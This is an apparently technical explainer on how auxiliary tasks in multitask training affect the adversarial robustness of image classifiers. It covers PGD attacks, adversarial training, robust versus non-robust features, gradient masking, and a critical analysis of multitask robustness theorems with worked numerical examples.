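# How auxiliary tasks change the adversarial robustness of classifiers

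## Adversarial examples, auxiliary tasks and the two kinds of feature

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Someone who knows an ordinary network's internals can make it return a wrong label by altering a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a network is robust to the extent that such alterations fail.

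Developers often train one network on more than one task. Alongside the main task, whose accuracy and robustness they care about, they may add an auxiliary task, such as estimating the distance to each part of a scene or predicting the angle by which an image has been rotated. Because the two tasks share most of the network, adding the auxiliary task changes what the shared part computes, which can make the main classifier easier or harder for an attacker to fool.

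### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the current definition of an adversarial example. For an input x with correct class c and a perturbation δ, x + δ is an adversarial example if the network's most probable class for x + δ is not c and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

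The size of δ is measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common budget is 8/255 in L-infinity. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so each value can change by at most about 3% of its range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

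Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot search every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound, because a better attack may fool the network on more images.

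The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it to test and train networks. For an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient, the derivative of the network's loss with respect to every value in the image. (The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.)
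3. Move each value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If any value now lies more than ε from where it began, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step, typically between seven and a hundred times.

For an L2 budget, the attacker scales the whole gradient to a fixed length instead of using only its signs. A related method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs less computation because it takes only one step, of size ε.

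Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]

For each batch of images, the developer attacks the current network, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and takes a training step. Danskin's theorem guarantees for smooth functions that such a step lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the guarantee does not strictly hold, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall consistently during training.

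Robustness of this kind comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of unaltered test images right, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, it scored 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Ordinarily trained networks do far worse under attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports one for CIFAR-10 with 92.20% accuracy on unaltered images, 0.99% at a budget of 2/255, and 0.00% at 8/255.

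### A second task on a shared encoder

In the usual design for two tasks, a shared encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, its representation. A main head turns the representation into the main label, and a separate auxiliary head turns it into the auxiliary answer. Lee and Lee (2022), in *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, train such a network on a weighted sum:

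total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss, with λ between 0 and 1

When λ is zero, the model trains on the main task alone. In their setup, the auxiliary task has its own images; other designs give the same images two sets of labels. In both designs, each loss updates only its own head and the encoder. After training, the developer can discard the auxiliary head. An attacker targeting the main label can then attack only the encoder and the main head, so the auxiliary task can have affected robustness only through the encoder's weights.

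Lee and Lee explain why an extra task helps by citing the computer scientist Rich Caruana, who described it as a source of inductive bias. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training examples about equally well, and the inductive bias is whatever besides the main labels determines which of those settings the network learns. With an auxiliary task in the loss, training favours encoders whose representation serves both tasks over encoders that serve only the main one. Lee and Lee compare the effect to having a larger training set.

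Caruana also used a rare control, shuffling the auxiliary labels among the examples to prevent transfer. Shuffling keeps the inputs and the amount of training the same but removes any relation between input and label. If a benefit survives the shuffle, it did not come from what the labels mean.

An auxiliary task may bias the model towards a representation that works badly for the main task, which researchers call negative transfer. A representation can also help accuracy on the main task but reduce robustness, because accuracy and robustness do not always depend on the same patterns in the data.

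### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made that last point precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The label y is either +1 or −1. A feature f is any function from inputs to numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is *useful* if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means that it correlates with the label.
- It is *robust* if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has picked, for each input, the allowed perturbation that hurts it most. Formally, the average of the minimum of y·f(x + δ) over all δ within the budget must be at least some γ > 0.
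- It is *useful but non-robust* if it correlates with the label on clean data and fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0.

The outline of an animal might be a robust feature, while a faint texture that happens to correlate with one class might be a non-robust one. Whether a feature is robust also depends on the perturbation budget, since a feature that stays useful under changes of 2/255 may not under changes of 8/255. Ordinary training learns both kinds because any useful feature lowers the loss.

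Ilyas and colleagues backed this with two experiments on altered training sets. In one, they tried to strip the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked an unrelated image at random and adjusted it over a thousand gradient steps, until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for it as for the training image. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label, so features that the robust network used should still predict the label, while anything left over from the random image should not. They then trained a new network on these images without attacks and tested it on the normal test set. As a control, they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead.

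| Training method and data | Unaltered test images | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Accuracy under attack rose from 4.49% to 48.20%, a large effect given that the new network's training included no attacks, and the control shows that rebuilding images does not produce it by itself. Adversarial training still does much better, with 70.90% against 21.85% at the larger perturbation budget. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this gap partly to differences between the rebuilt images and natural ones and partly to ordinary failure to generalise. The method also cannot replace adversarial training, since it needs an adversarially trained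 network to begin with. The experiment matters for auxiliary tasks because it shows that changing the training signal can change robustness even when the training procedure stays the same.

The other experiment kept only non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a wrong class, and used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to perturb the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a slightly perturbed image of a dog might be labelled "cat". The whole set looks mislabelled to a person, and only the perturbation connects each image to its new label.

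A new network trained on these pairs could classify unmodified CIFAR-10 test images by their correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong classes in the training pairs had been chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class had been relabelled as the next one on the list. Guessing gives 10%. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that predict labels on unmodified photographs.

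In the random version, however, a network can still learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling destroys the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the assigned class, and a network can learn from that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points out of an accuracy of 88%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed rule prevents this. Every image of a dog gets the same wrong label, but its robust features still indicate "dog" because a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse them. A network that learned from those features would do worse on the normal test set, so the 43.7% is the more reliable figure.

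Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by building adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He trained ten other networks along with the target, and at each step he changed the image to lower both the target's loss for the wrong class and the other ten networks' loss for the right class. With perturbations limited to 8/255 in L-infinity norm, these examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. They transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD examples. When he repeated the fixed-rule relabelling, a network trained on PGD examples reached 23.7% accuracy on the normal test set, compared with 2.5% for one trained on his examples.

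He added a toy case with all-black or all-white images, a little pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple linear classifier classifies these images perfectly at budgets up to 0.9. A standard network trained until it fitted nearly every example, including those with wrong labels, changed its answer on almost all test images at a budget of 0.01. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

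Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples, and that useful non-robust features exist and will keep causing them however well the other causes are fixed. That seems right, but it means an auxiliary task could improve robustness either by favouring robust features or merely by reducing overfitting, and a rise in robust accuracy alone does not show which happened. Salvatore and colleagues offer another explanation. They estimate that the inputs an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas natural images of a class fill roughly 20, so every image lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with a lower dimension for these inputs had higher robust accuracy, but this correlation does not show what in training lowers the dimension.

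### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues had already used a model simple enough for proofs to explain why ordinary training relies on the fragile kind of feature. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

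With d = 10,000 and η = 4/√d = 0.04, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. A classifier that ignores x₁ and uses the sign of this average therefore exceeds the 95% accuracy of using x₁ alone.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.08 can subtract 0.08y from each weak feature. This changes the feature's mean from 0.04y to −0.04y, which is the mean it would have in the opposite class, so the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. The attacker cannot change the sign of x₁, which is either +1 or −1 and would have to move by more than 1. In this model x₁ is the robust feature and the other 10,000 are non-robust.

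The conflict arises with any training method. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − κ has robust accuracy of at most κ·p/(1 − p) against this attacker. When p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The paper analyses the training of a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the features, with a hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·w·x) and a penalty on large weights. The weak features are statistically interchangeable, and because the loss is convex and the penalty is lower for even weights, the best solution weights them equally. They then act as one pooled feature with mean 4y and variance 1. If the classifier gave this pooled feature less weight than x₁, the pooled feature would sometimes fail to outweigh x₁ in the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong. The loss from those cases alone would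 exceed the total loss of a classifier that gives x₁ no weight. (The proof needs p ≤ 0.975, because an x₁ that was almost never wrong would merit more weight.) So ordinary training puts most weight on the pooled feature, and the resulting classifier has accuracy above 99% on clean data and below 1% under attack.

Adversarial training fits the classifier to the worst perturbation of each input, which for a linear classifier lowers the margin y·w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Without the perturbation, a weak feature with positive weight wᵢ adds wᵢη to the margin on average. With it, the feature adds wᵢ(η − ε), which is negative once ε exceeds η. The feature also adds noise and incurs the weight penalty, so its best weight is then zero. The feature x₁ still adds w₁(2p − 1 − ε) on average, or 0.82w₁ with these numbers, so it keeps a positive weight. The resulting classifier is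 95% accurate with or without an attack.

The model is pessimistic by assumption, because its data allow no classifier that is both very accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still doesn't find it. Some of the model's behaviour also appears in real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training dropped every pixel whose correlation was below a threshold set by the budget. When they used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Choosing the right features was enough, at least for a linear classifier on an easy task. An auxiliary task would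 have to produce a similar selection indirectly, by making the robust features more useful to the shared encoder.

### Input gradients and parameter gradients

Papers on auxiliary tasks often invoke "gradient alignment" between tasks, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The term can refer to input gradients or parameter gradients, and two tasks can be aligned in one sense but not the other. Input gradients show which changes to the image raise each loss, which matters for attacks on a finished network. Parameter gradients show how training on each task would change the shared weights.

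A small example network has two input values, a and b, and an encoder with two units, u and v, each a weighted sum of a and b. Each task has a score, and the task's loss falls by one whenever the score rises by one.

Suppose units u and v both compute a + b, the main head uses only u, and the auxiliary head uses only v. Lowering a or b raises both losses equally, so the input gradients have a cosine of 1, and the same attack harms both tasks. But the two losses depend on different weights, so the parameter gradients have a cosine of 0, and training on the auxiliary task doesn't change the main classifier.

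Now let u = a and v = b − a, and let the main head's score be u and the auxiliary head's score be u + v, which equals b. The main loss depends only on a and the auxiliary loss only on b, so the cosine between their input gradients is 0. But both scores contain u, so a training step on either loss moves u's weights in the same direction. The cosine between the parameter gradients over all four weights is about 0.71. Here training on the auxiliary task changes the main classifier, even though an attack on one task does not harm the other.

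Some published results concern input gradients and others concern parameter gradients. Ilyas and colleagues' "Gradient alignment" theorem compares a classifier's input gradient with the line between the centres of two classes, and it involves no second task. Lee and Lee derive how the auxiliary loss affects shared features and, through back-propagation, the encoder's weights, so their result concerns parameter gradients. The claim that more tasks mean more robustness depends on input gradients.

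### Gradient masking

PGD depends entirely on the input gradient to find adversarial examples. In gradient masking, the gradient is zero or too noisy to show which direction increases the loss, so PGD finds no adversarial examples and the network looks robust, even though as many exist as before.

Simply multiplying a classifier's final scores by 1,000 changes neither its predicted labels nor its adversarial examples. But it brings the usual cross-entropy loss so close to zero on correctly classified images that the computer can round the gradient to zero. When this happens, PGD, which uses the gradient's sign to choose each step, stays at its starting point, and measured robust accuracy rises sharply.

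Training can unintentionally cause a related failure. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step FGSM examples at large budgets and found that the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD. Weak tests can also yield impossible results. Mądry and colleagues cite a defence, tested only with FGSM, with a reported accuracy of 70% at an L-infinity budget of 0.7. This is impossible because, with colour values between 0 and 1, a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into the same flat grey.

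Several checks help to expose masking. One is to run the attack for longer and vary it. Ilyas and colleagues ran up to 2,500 PGD steps, and an attack with a different loss, against their network trained on robust-feature images; its accuracy never fell by more than two points and levelled off at 48.27%. Another is to craft adversarial examples on a separate network and transfer them. An attacker with full access to a network should do better than one working from a copy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, scored 50.0% under direct seven-step PGD and 64.2% on examples made with an independently trained copy. If transferred examples lower accuracy more than the direct attack does, the direct attack's gradients are probably at fault. The most demanding check is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Auxiliary training needs these checks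 as much as any other defence does, because a second loss can change the size of the main head's scores, and the scaling example shows that this alone can stop PGD.

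## Theory: what happens when several tasks are attacked together

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta et al., 2020) gives the best-known theoretical argument that more tasks make a network more robust. The argument concerns an attacker who wants to damage several of the network's tasks with one perturbation. The perturbation that does the most harm to one task usually does less harm to another, so the attacker has to compromise, and the theorem quantifies that compromise. The theorem does not cover an attacker who targets only the main task and therefore doesn't have to compromise.

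### How far a small perturbation can raise a loss

The argument builds on a result for a single loss from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). Mao and colleagues define a network's vulnerability as the average rise in the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget.

Let g be the input gradient at some image. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ, which is each value's slope times its change, added up over the whole image. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker does best by pointing δ along g, which raises the loss by ε times the L2 norm of g. With an L-infinity budget, the best choice is the FGSM step, and the rise is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, known as the L1 norm. Either way:

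rise in loss ≈ ε × norm of the input gradient

For a two-value image with g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the rise is 0.5 under the L2 budget and 0.7 under the L-infinity budget.

This first-order estimate treats the loss as linear and ignores curvature. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that curvature could dominate for perturbations of realistic size, so they tested the estimate. They trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences at several strengths, and compared each network's average gradient norm with the share of images for which PGD could change the predicted class. Plotted against each other, the two measures fell almost on one curve, regardless of the defence. But the attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is six times larger, and the estimate may be much less accurate at that size.

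The estimate also applies to the loss rather than the network's answers, so, as they note, rescaling the weights changes the measured vulnerability without changing any answer. The choice of images matters too. During their training runs, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images.

### Averaging the gradients of several tasks

Suppose an attacker targets M tasks, and let rᵢ be the input gradient of task i's loss. Mao and colleagues define the joint loss as the average of the M losses, so its input gradient is the average of the task gradients:

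R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M

By the first-order estimate, an attack with an L2 budget of ε raises the joint loss by ε‖R‖, where ‖R‖ is the L2 norm of R. If all the task gradients point the same way, R is as long as each of them. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel and R is shorter. Squaring the norm and averaging over images gives:

average of ‖R‖² = (1/M²) × [ sum over tasks of the average of ‖rᵢ‖² + 2 × sum over pairs of the average of rᵢ·rⱼ ]

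Mao and colleagues then assume that each task's gradient averages to zero over the images and that all the tasks have the same mean squared norm, σ². With zero averages, the average of rᵢ·rⱼ is a covariance, and dividing it by σ² gives a correlation ρᵢⱼ between −1 and 1. The right-hand side simplifies to σ²/M times (1 + (2/M) × the sum of the correlations). Taking the square root gives the theorem:

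joint vulnerability is proportional to √[ (1 + (2/M) × sum of ρᵢⱼ over all pairs) / M ]

If the tasks are uncorrelated, the sum is zero and the factor is 1/√M, which Mao and colleagues state as a corollary.

| Tasks attacked | Correlation of every pair | Vulnerability relative to one task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.46 |

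Five tasks form ten pairs, so a correlation of 0.2 between every pair gives √[(1 + (2/5) × 2)/5] = √0.36 = 0.60. The last row shows how quickly the returns diminish. When every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, the factor cannot fall below √ρ however many tasks there are. For ρ = 0.2, this limit is about 0.45.

Under Mao and colleagues' theorem, halving the vulnerability takes four times as many tasks, even when the tasks are uncorrelated. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, overstates this result when it describes them as proving that robustness is "proportional to the number of tasks".

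The decrease also depends on defining the joint loss as an average. If it were a sum, R would be M times longer, and for uncorrelated tasks the vulnerability would instead grow as √M. Both definitions describe the same attack on the same network. As tasks are added, the total damage increases but the damage per task shrinks, and "more robust" in the theorem refers to the damage per task.

Mao and colleagues use the result to explain why segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, are harder to attack than classifiers. If each pixel's label counts as a task, a segmentation network has thousands of tasks. As predicted, the joint gradient of a street-scene segmentation network shrank as they included more of its output pixels. This is a favourable case for the theorem because all the tasks use the same kind of loss.

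### Zero averages and small L2 perturbations

The theorem describes the gradients as independent and identically distributed but also allows them to be correlated, which independent gradients cannot be. The proof requires only that the gradients average to zero and have equal mean squared norms.

Mao and colleagues justify the zero averages by saying that the model has converged, but convergence concerns gradients with respect to the parameters, and gradients with respect to the input can still have a nonzero average. For example, fitting y = wx to the points (1, 0) and (2, 3) by least squares gives w = 1.2. At that weight, the derivative of the squared error with respect to w averages to zero, while the derivative with respect to x averages 0.72. The theorem doesn't need the zero-average assumption if each covariance is replaced with the average of rᵢ·rⱼ. The corollary does need it, because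 gradients that vary independently can still share an average direction and so fail to cancel.

A smaller gap is that the proof calculates the root mean square of ‖R‖, while the first-order estimate uses its mean. The root mean square is never smaller than the mean, so the theorem gives an upper bound on the joint vulnerability. The two are proportional only if gradient norms vary across images in the same way regardless of the number of tasks.

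The choice of norm has larger consequences. Mao and colleagues set the attack norm to L2 "without loss of generality", but the result can fail for other norms. Suppose an image has two values, and the tasks' gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an L2 norm of 0.71, as the theorem predicts. But the L1 norm, which determines the damage from an L-infinity attack, is 1 for each task separately and 1 for the average, so there is no gain. An L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can change both values by the full ε, even though each matters to a different task. Under an L2 budget, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the other.

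Real gradients may be less extreme. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the L1 and L2 norms were almost perfectly proportional across their networks. If the same were true of averaged gradients, the theorem would carry over to L-infinity attacks, but their networks had only one task each. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the predicted benefit under L2 attacks but no reliable benefit under L-infinity attacks, the kind Mao and colleagues used in their own experiments. They also found no reliable benefit at attack budgets above 4/255, where the first-order estimate has less support.

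### Unequal gradient norms

The assumption of equal norms is the hardest to defend, because the norm of a gradient depends partly on the units of the loss. Measuring depth errors in millimetres instead of metres makes the loss and its input gradient 1,000 times larger for the same predictions. Mao and colleagues found that the joint gradient norm fell as they added tasks, except when they added depth estimation. They attributed this exception to the large range of values that depth can take.

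For two tasks with weights α₁ and α₂ in the joint loss, the general formula is:

‖R‖² = α₁²‖r₁‖² + α₂²‖r₂‖² + 2α₁α₂ r₁·r₂

If the main task's gradient has norm 1, the auxiliary task's has norm 10, and the two are perpendicular, then with weights of ½ each the joint gradient has norm ‖R‖ = √(0.25 + 25) ≈ 5.0. The joint loss is about five times as vulnerable as the main loss alone, whereas the theorem's factor for two uncorrelated gradients would be 0.71.

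With weights of 1 and 0.01 instead, ‖R‖ = √(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.005, so adding the auxiliary task makes almost no difference. Developers often choose weights like these when they add a task purely to help the main one. Mao and colleagues used auxiliary weights between 0.001 and 0.1 when they tested attacks on a single task. At such weights, cancellation between gradients is usually too small to explain either an increase or a decrease in robustness.

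Unequal norms also determine which task's loss rises more. In the equal-weight example, the attack that most increases the joint loss points almost entirely along the auxiliary gradient. It raises the auxiliary loss by 9.95ε, nearly the maximum of 10ε, and the main loss by only 0.1ε. The main task looks robust because the attack is aimed mostly at the auxiliary task.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, observed this in networks that performed segmentation, depth estimation and surface-normal prediction (the direction each surface faces) on indoor photographs. Attacking the sum of the three losses damaged each task about as much as attacking segmentation alone. In a network whose tasks shared the whole encoder, PGD on the summed loss worsened the tasks' scores by 58.8% on average, while PGD on the depth loss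 alone worsened them by 105.7%. When the researchers divided each task's gradient by that task's current loss before summing, the average damage from the joint attack rose to 88.5%. A network can therefore do well against an attack on the summed loss partly because the sum is badly balanced.

A later theorem allows for unequal weights and norms but loses their effect in the final formula. Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GAT*, state that the joint vulnerability of two tasks is proportional to:

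√[ 1 + 2α₁α₂Cov(r₁, r₂) / (α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²) ]

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the mean squared norms of the two gradients. This expression comes from dividing the general formula by √(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²) and treating that factor as a constant, which is valid only while the weights and norms stay fixed. For uncorrelated tasks the expression is always 1, so it gives the same answer for the two examples above, even though ‖R‖ is 5.0 in one and 1.005 in the other.

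The paper also tests whether the angle between two tasks' gradients predicts robust accuracy. Among adversarially trained models, the cosine of this angle had a correlation of −0.87 with robust accuracy, which fits the idea that less aligned tasks are harder to attack. Among ordinarily trained models, the cosine did not predict robustness. The paper doesn't specify whether it used gradients with respect to the inputs or the parameters, although the theorem being tested concerns input gradients.

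### Adding one more task to the attack

In their 2021 paper, Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than the number of tasks. They define marginal vulnerability as the change in a trained network's joint vulnerability when an attacker who already targets N of its tasks adds one more. A positive value means that the new task makes the joint loss easier to raise.

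For equally weighted tasks, they derive this first-order bound:

marginal vulnerability ≤ ε × (average gradient norm of the new task + largest average gradient norm among the existing tasks)

Because N does not appear on the right-hand side, they conclude that the increase in vulnerability depends only on how robust the new task is and how weak the weakest existing task is, not on how many tasks the attacker already targets.

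The bound does not support that conclusion. It is only an upper limit, so it cannot prove that vulnerability rises. Because it is a sum of two norms, it is also never negative, so it always allows for a rise. Suppose the attacker targets two uncorrelated tasks with gradients of norm 1, then adds a third of the same kind. The norm of the joint gradient falls from 0.71 to 0.58, so the marginal vulnerability is −0.13ε, although the bound is +2ε. The example also shows that marginal vulnerability can depend on N even though its upper limit does not.

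A tighter limit follows from the triangle inequality, which states that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The new joint gradient is N/(N + 1) times the old one plus 1/(N + 1) times the new task's gradient, so:

marginal vulnerability ≤ (ε × average gradient norm of the new task − joint vulnerability with N tasks) / (N + 1)

This version of the bound can be negative, and it depends on N because one more task has less influence on an average that already includes many. It also supports part of Ghamizi and colleagues' argument. To first order, a new task can make the joint loss more vulnerable only if its gradient norm is larger than the current joint gradient's. If the third task in the example had a gradient of norm 10, the joint norm would rise from 0.71 to 3.37. First-order vulnerability would then increase by 2.66ε, compared with a limit of 3.10ε from the triangle inequality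 and 11ε from the original bound.

The evidence that vulnerability rises is therefore experimental. When Ghamizi and colleagues added tasks to the attack one at a time, the joint vulnerability often went up, and in some sequences most of the increase came when they added segmentation. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which proposes to detect attacks by comparing the outputs of different tasks, still cites their work as demonstrating that, in general, the vulnerability of individual tasks matters more than the number of tasks or their correlation. But correlation matters whenever the norms are comparable, as the difference between 0.71 and 1.00 for two tasks shows.

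### Attacks on the main task alone

A developer who adds an auxiliary task to protect a classifier usually cares about an attacker who targets only the classifier. To first order, that attacker can raise the main loss by ε times the norm of the main task's input gradient. This increase does not depend on the other tasks' gradients or on the number of tasks, M.

A model can resist attacks on the joint loss while its main task remains easy to attack. If two tasks have opposite gradients of equal norm, their correlation is −1 and the theorem's factor is 0. No small perturbation can raise the joint loss, because any increase in one task's loss is cancelled by a decrease in the other's. The main task is still just as easy to attack as it would be alone. If the gradients are perpendicular and have norm 1, the best joint attack raises the main loss by 0.71ε, but an attacker who ignores the auxiliary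 task can raise it by the full ε. Mao and colleagues recognise that an attack on one task is more effective against that task than a joint attack. They also claim that training on several tasks protects against single-task attacks, but they base this on experiments, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The theorem doesn't settle this because M counts the tasks the attacker targets, whereas the developer wants to know how training on another task affects robustness. Marginal vulnerability has the same limitation, since it compares two attacks on one trained network. The developer needs to compare two networks, one trained with the auxiliary task and one without.

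By the chain rule, the main task's input gradient is the derivative of the main loss with respect to the representation, multiplied by the derivative of the representation with respect to the image. Auxiliary training can alter both derivatives by changing the encoder's weights, so the main gradient may be longer or shorter than it would be without auxiliary training.

The theorem takes the correlations between tasks as given, but the encoder also affects them. Every task's input gradient passes through the encoder. If the encoder responds much more strongly to one pattern in the image than to any other, the gradients can all point towards that pattern, even when the heads use the representation in different ways. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when they attacked surface-normal prediction. The ratio of the damage to the other two tasks to the damage to the target was 0.17 when the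 tasks shared no encoder layers and 0.53 when they shared all of them. Sharing an encoder lets an auxiliary task help the main one, but here it also made an attack on one task more harmful to the others.

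## Theory: how an auxiliary loss shifts the shared classifier

To see how training on an auxiliary task changes the shared encoder, start with a single step of gradient descent.

### One training step

Let g_main and g_aux be the parameter gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights. The developer minimises the main loss plus *a* times the auxiliary loss, so a step of size s changes the shared weights by −s(g_main + a·g_aux). If the step is small, the main loss changes by the dot product of g_main with that change:

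fall in main loss ≈ s × ( ‖g_main‖² + a × g_main·g_aux )

The first term is the progress the main task would make alone, and the second is what the auxiliary task adds or takes away. Suppose g_main has norm 1, g_aux has norm 2, and *a* is 0.5. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.5, the bracket equals 1.5 and the main loss falls 1.5 times as fast as it would without the auxiliary task. If the cosine is −0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 and the main loss falls half as fast as it would without the auxiliary task.

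This is the usual reason for preferring auxiliary tasks whose parameter gradients align with the main task's. But the calculation concerns the loss on unaltered images. Robustness depends on the worst-case loss, whose gradient, g_robust, is the derivative of the main loss at the attacked images. The same training step gives:

fall in worst-case loss ≈ s × ( g_robust·g_main + a × g_robust·g_aux )

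The auxiliary task therefore helps robustness at this step only if g_aux aligns with g_robust, and alignment with g_main doesn't guarantee that. If g_main is 60° from g_robust and 60° from g_aux, the angle between g_robust and g_aux can be anything from 0° to 120°. Under adversarial training, g_robust replaces g_main in the update, but the auxiliary task still contributes a × g_robust·g_aux.

Cosines measured at the end of training are even less informative. Joint training converges where g_main + a·g_aux = 0, so the two gradients there are exactly opposed unless both are zero. This is true for both helpful and harmful auxiliary tasks, so a negative cosine in a finished network is not evidence that the tasks conflicted earlier in training.

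### An invented example with two features

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two independent, normally distributed features. Feature 1 has mean y and standard deviation 1. Feature 2 has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and an attacker can move each feature by up to 0.3 (an L-infinity budget).

If both weights are positive, the attacker moves both features towards the wrong class. Feature 1 then has mean 0.7y and still indicates the right label. Feature 2 has mean −0.1y and indicates the wrong label, so it is non-robust.

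Early in training, when a classifier with logistic loss has small positive weights, the direction that lowers the ordinary loss fastest is proportional to (1, 0.2), the two means. The direction that lowers the worst-case loss fastest is proportional to (0.7, −0.1). The direction (0, 1) has a dot product of 0.2 with the first and −0.1 with the second, so an auxiliary task that pushes the weights that way speeds up ordinary learning and harms robustness. A push in the opposite direction slows ordinary learning and improves robustness.

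By the end of ordinary training, each weight is proportional to the feature's mean divided by its variance, which gives 1/1 and 0.2/0.01, or (1, 20). (Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no prediction.) With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies are:

clean accuracy = Φ( (w₁ + 0.2w₂) / √(w₁² + 0.01w₂²) )

robust accuracy = Φ( (w₁ + 0.2w₂ − 0.3|w₁| − 0.3|w₂|) / √(w₁² + 0.01w₂²) )

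| Weights | How they arise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 20) | Ordinary training | 98.7% | 28.0% |
| (1.5, 20) | Auxiliary task adds 0.5 to the first weight | 98.6% | 35.2% |
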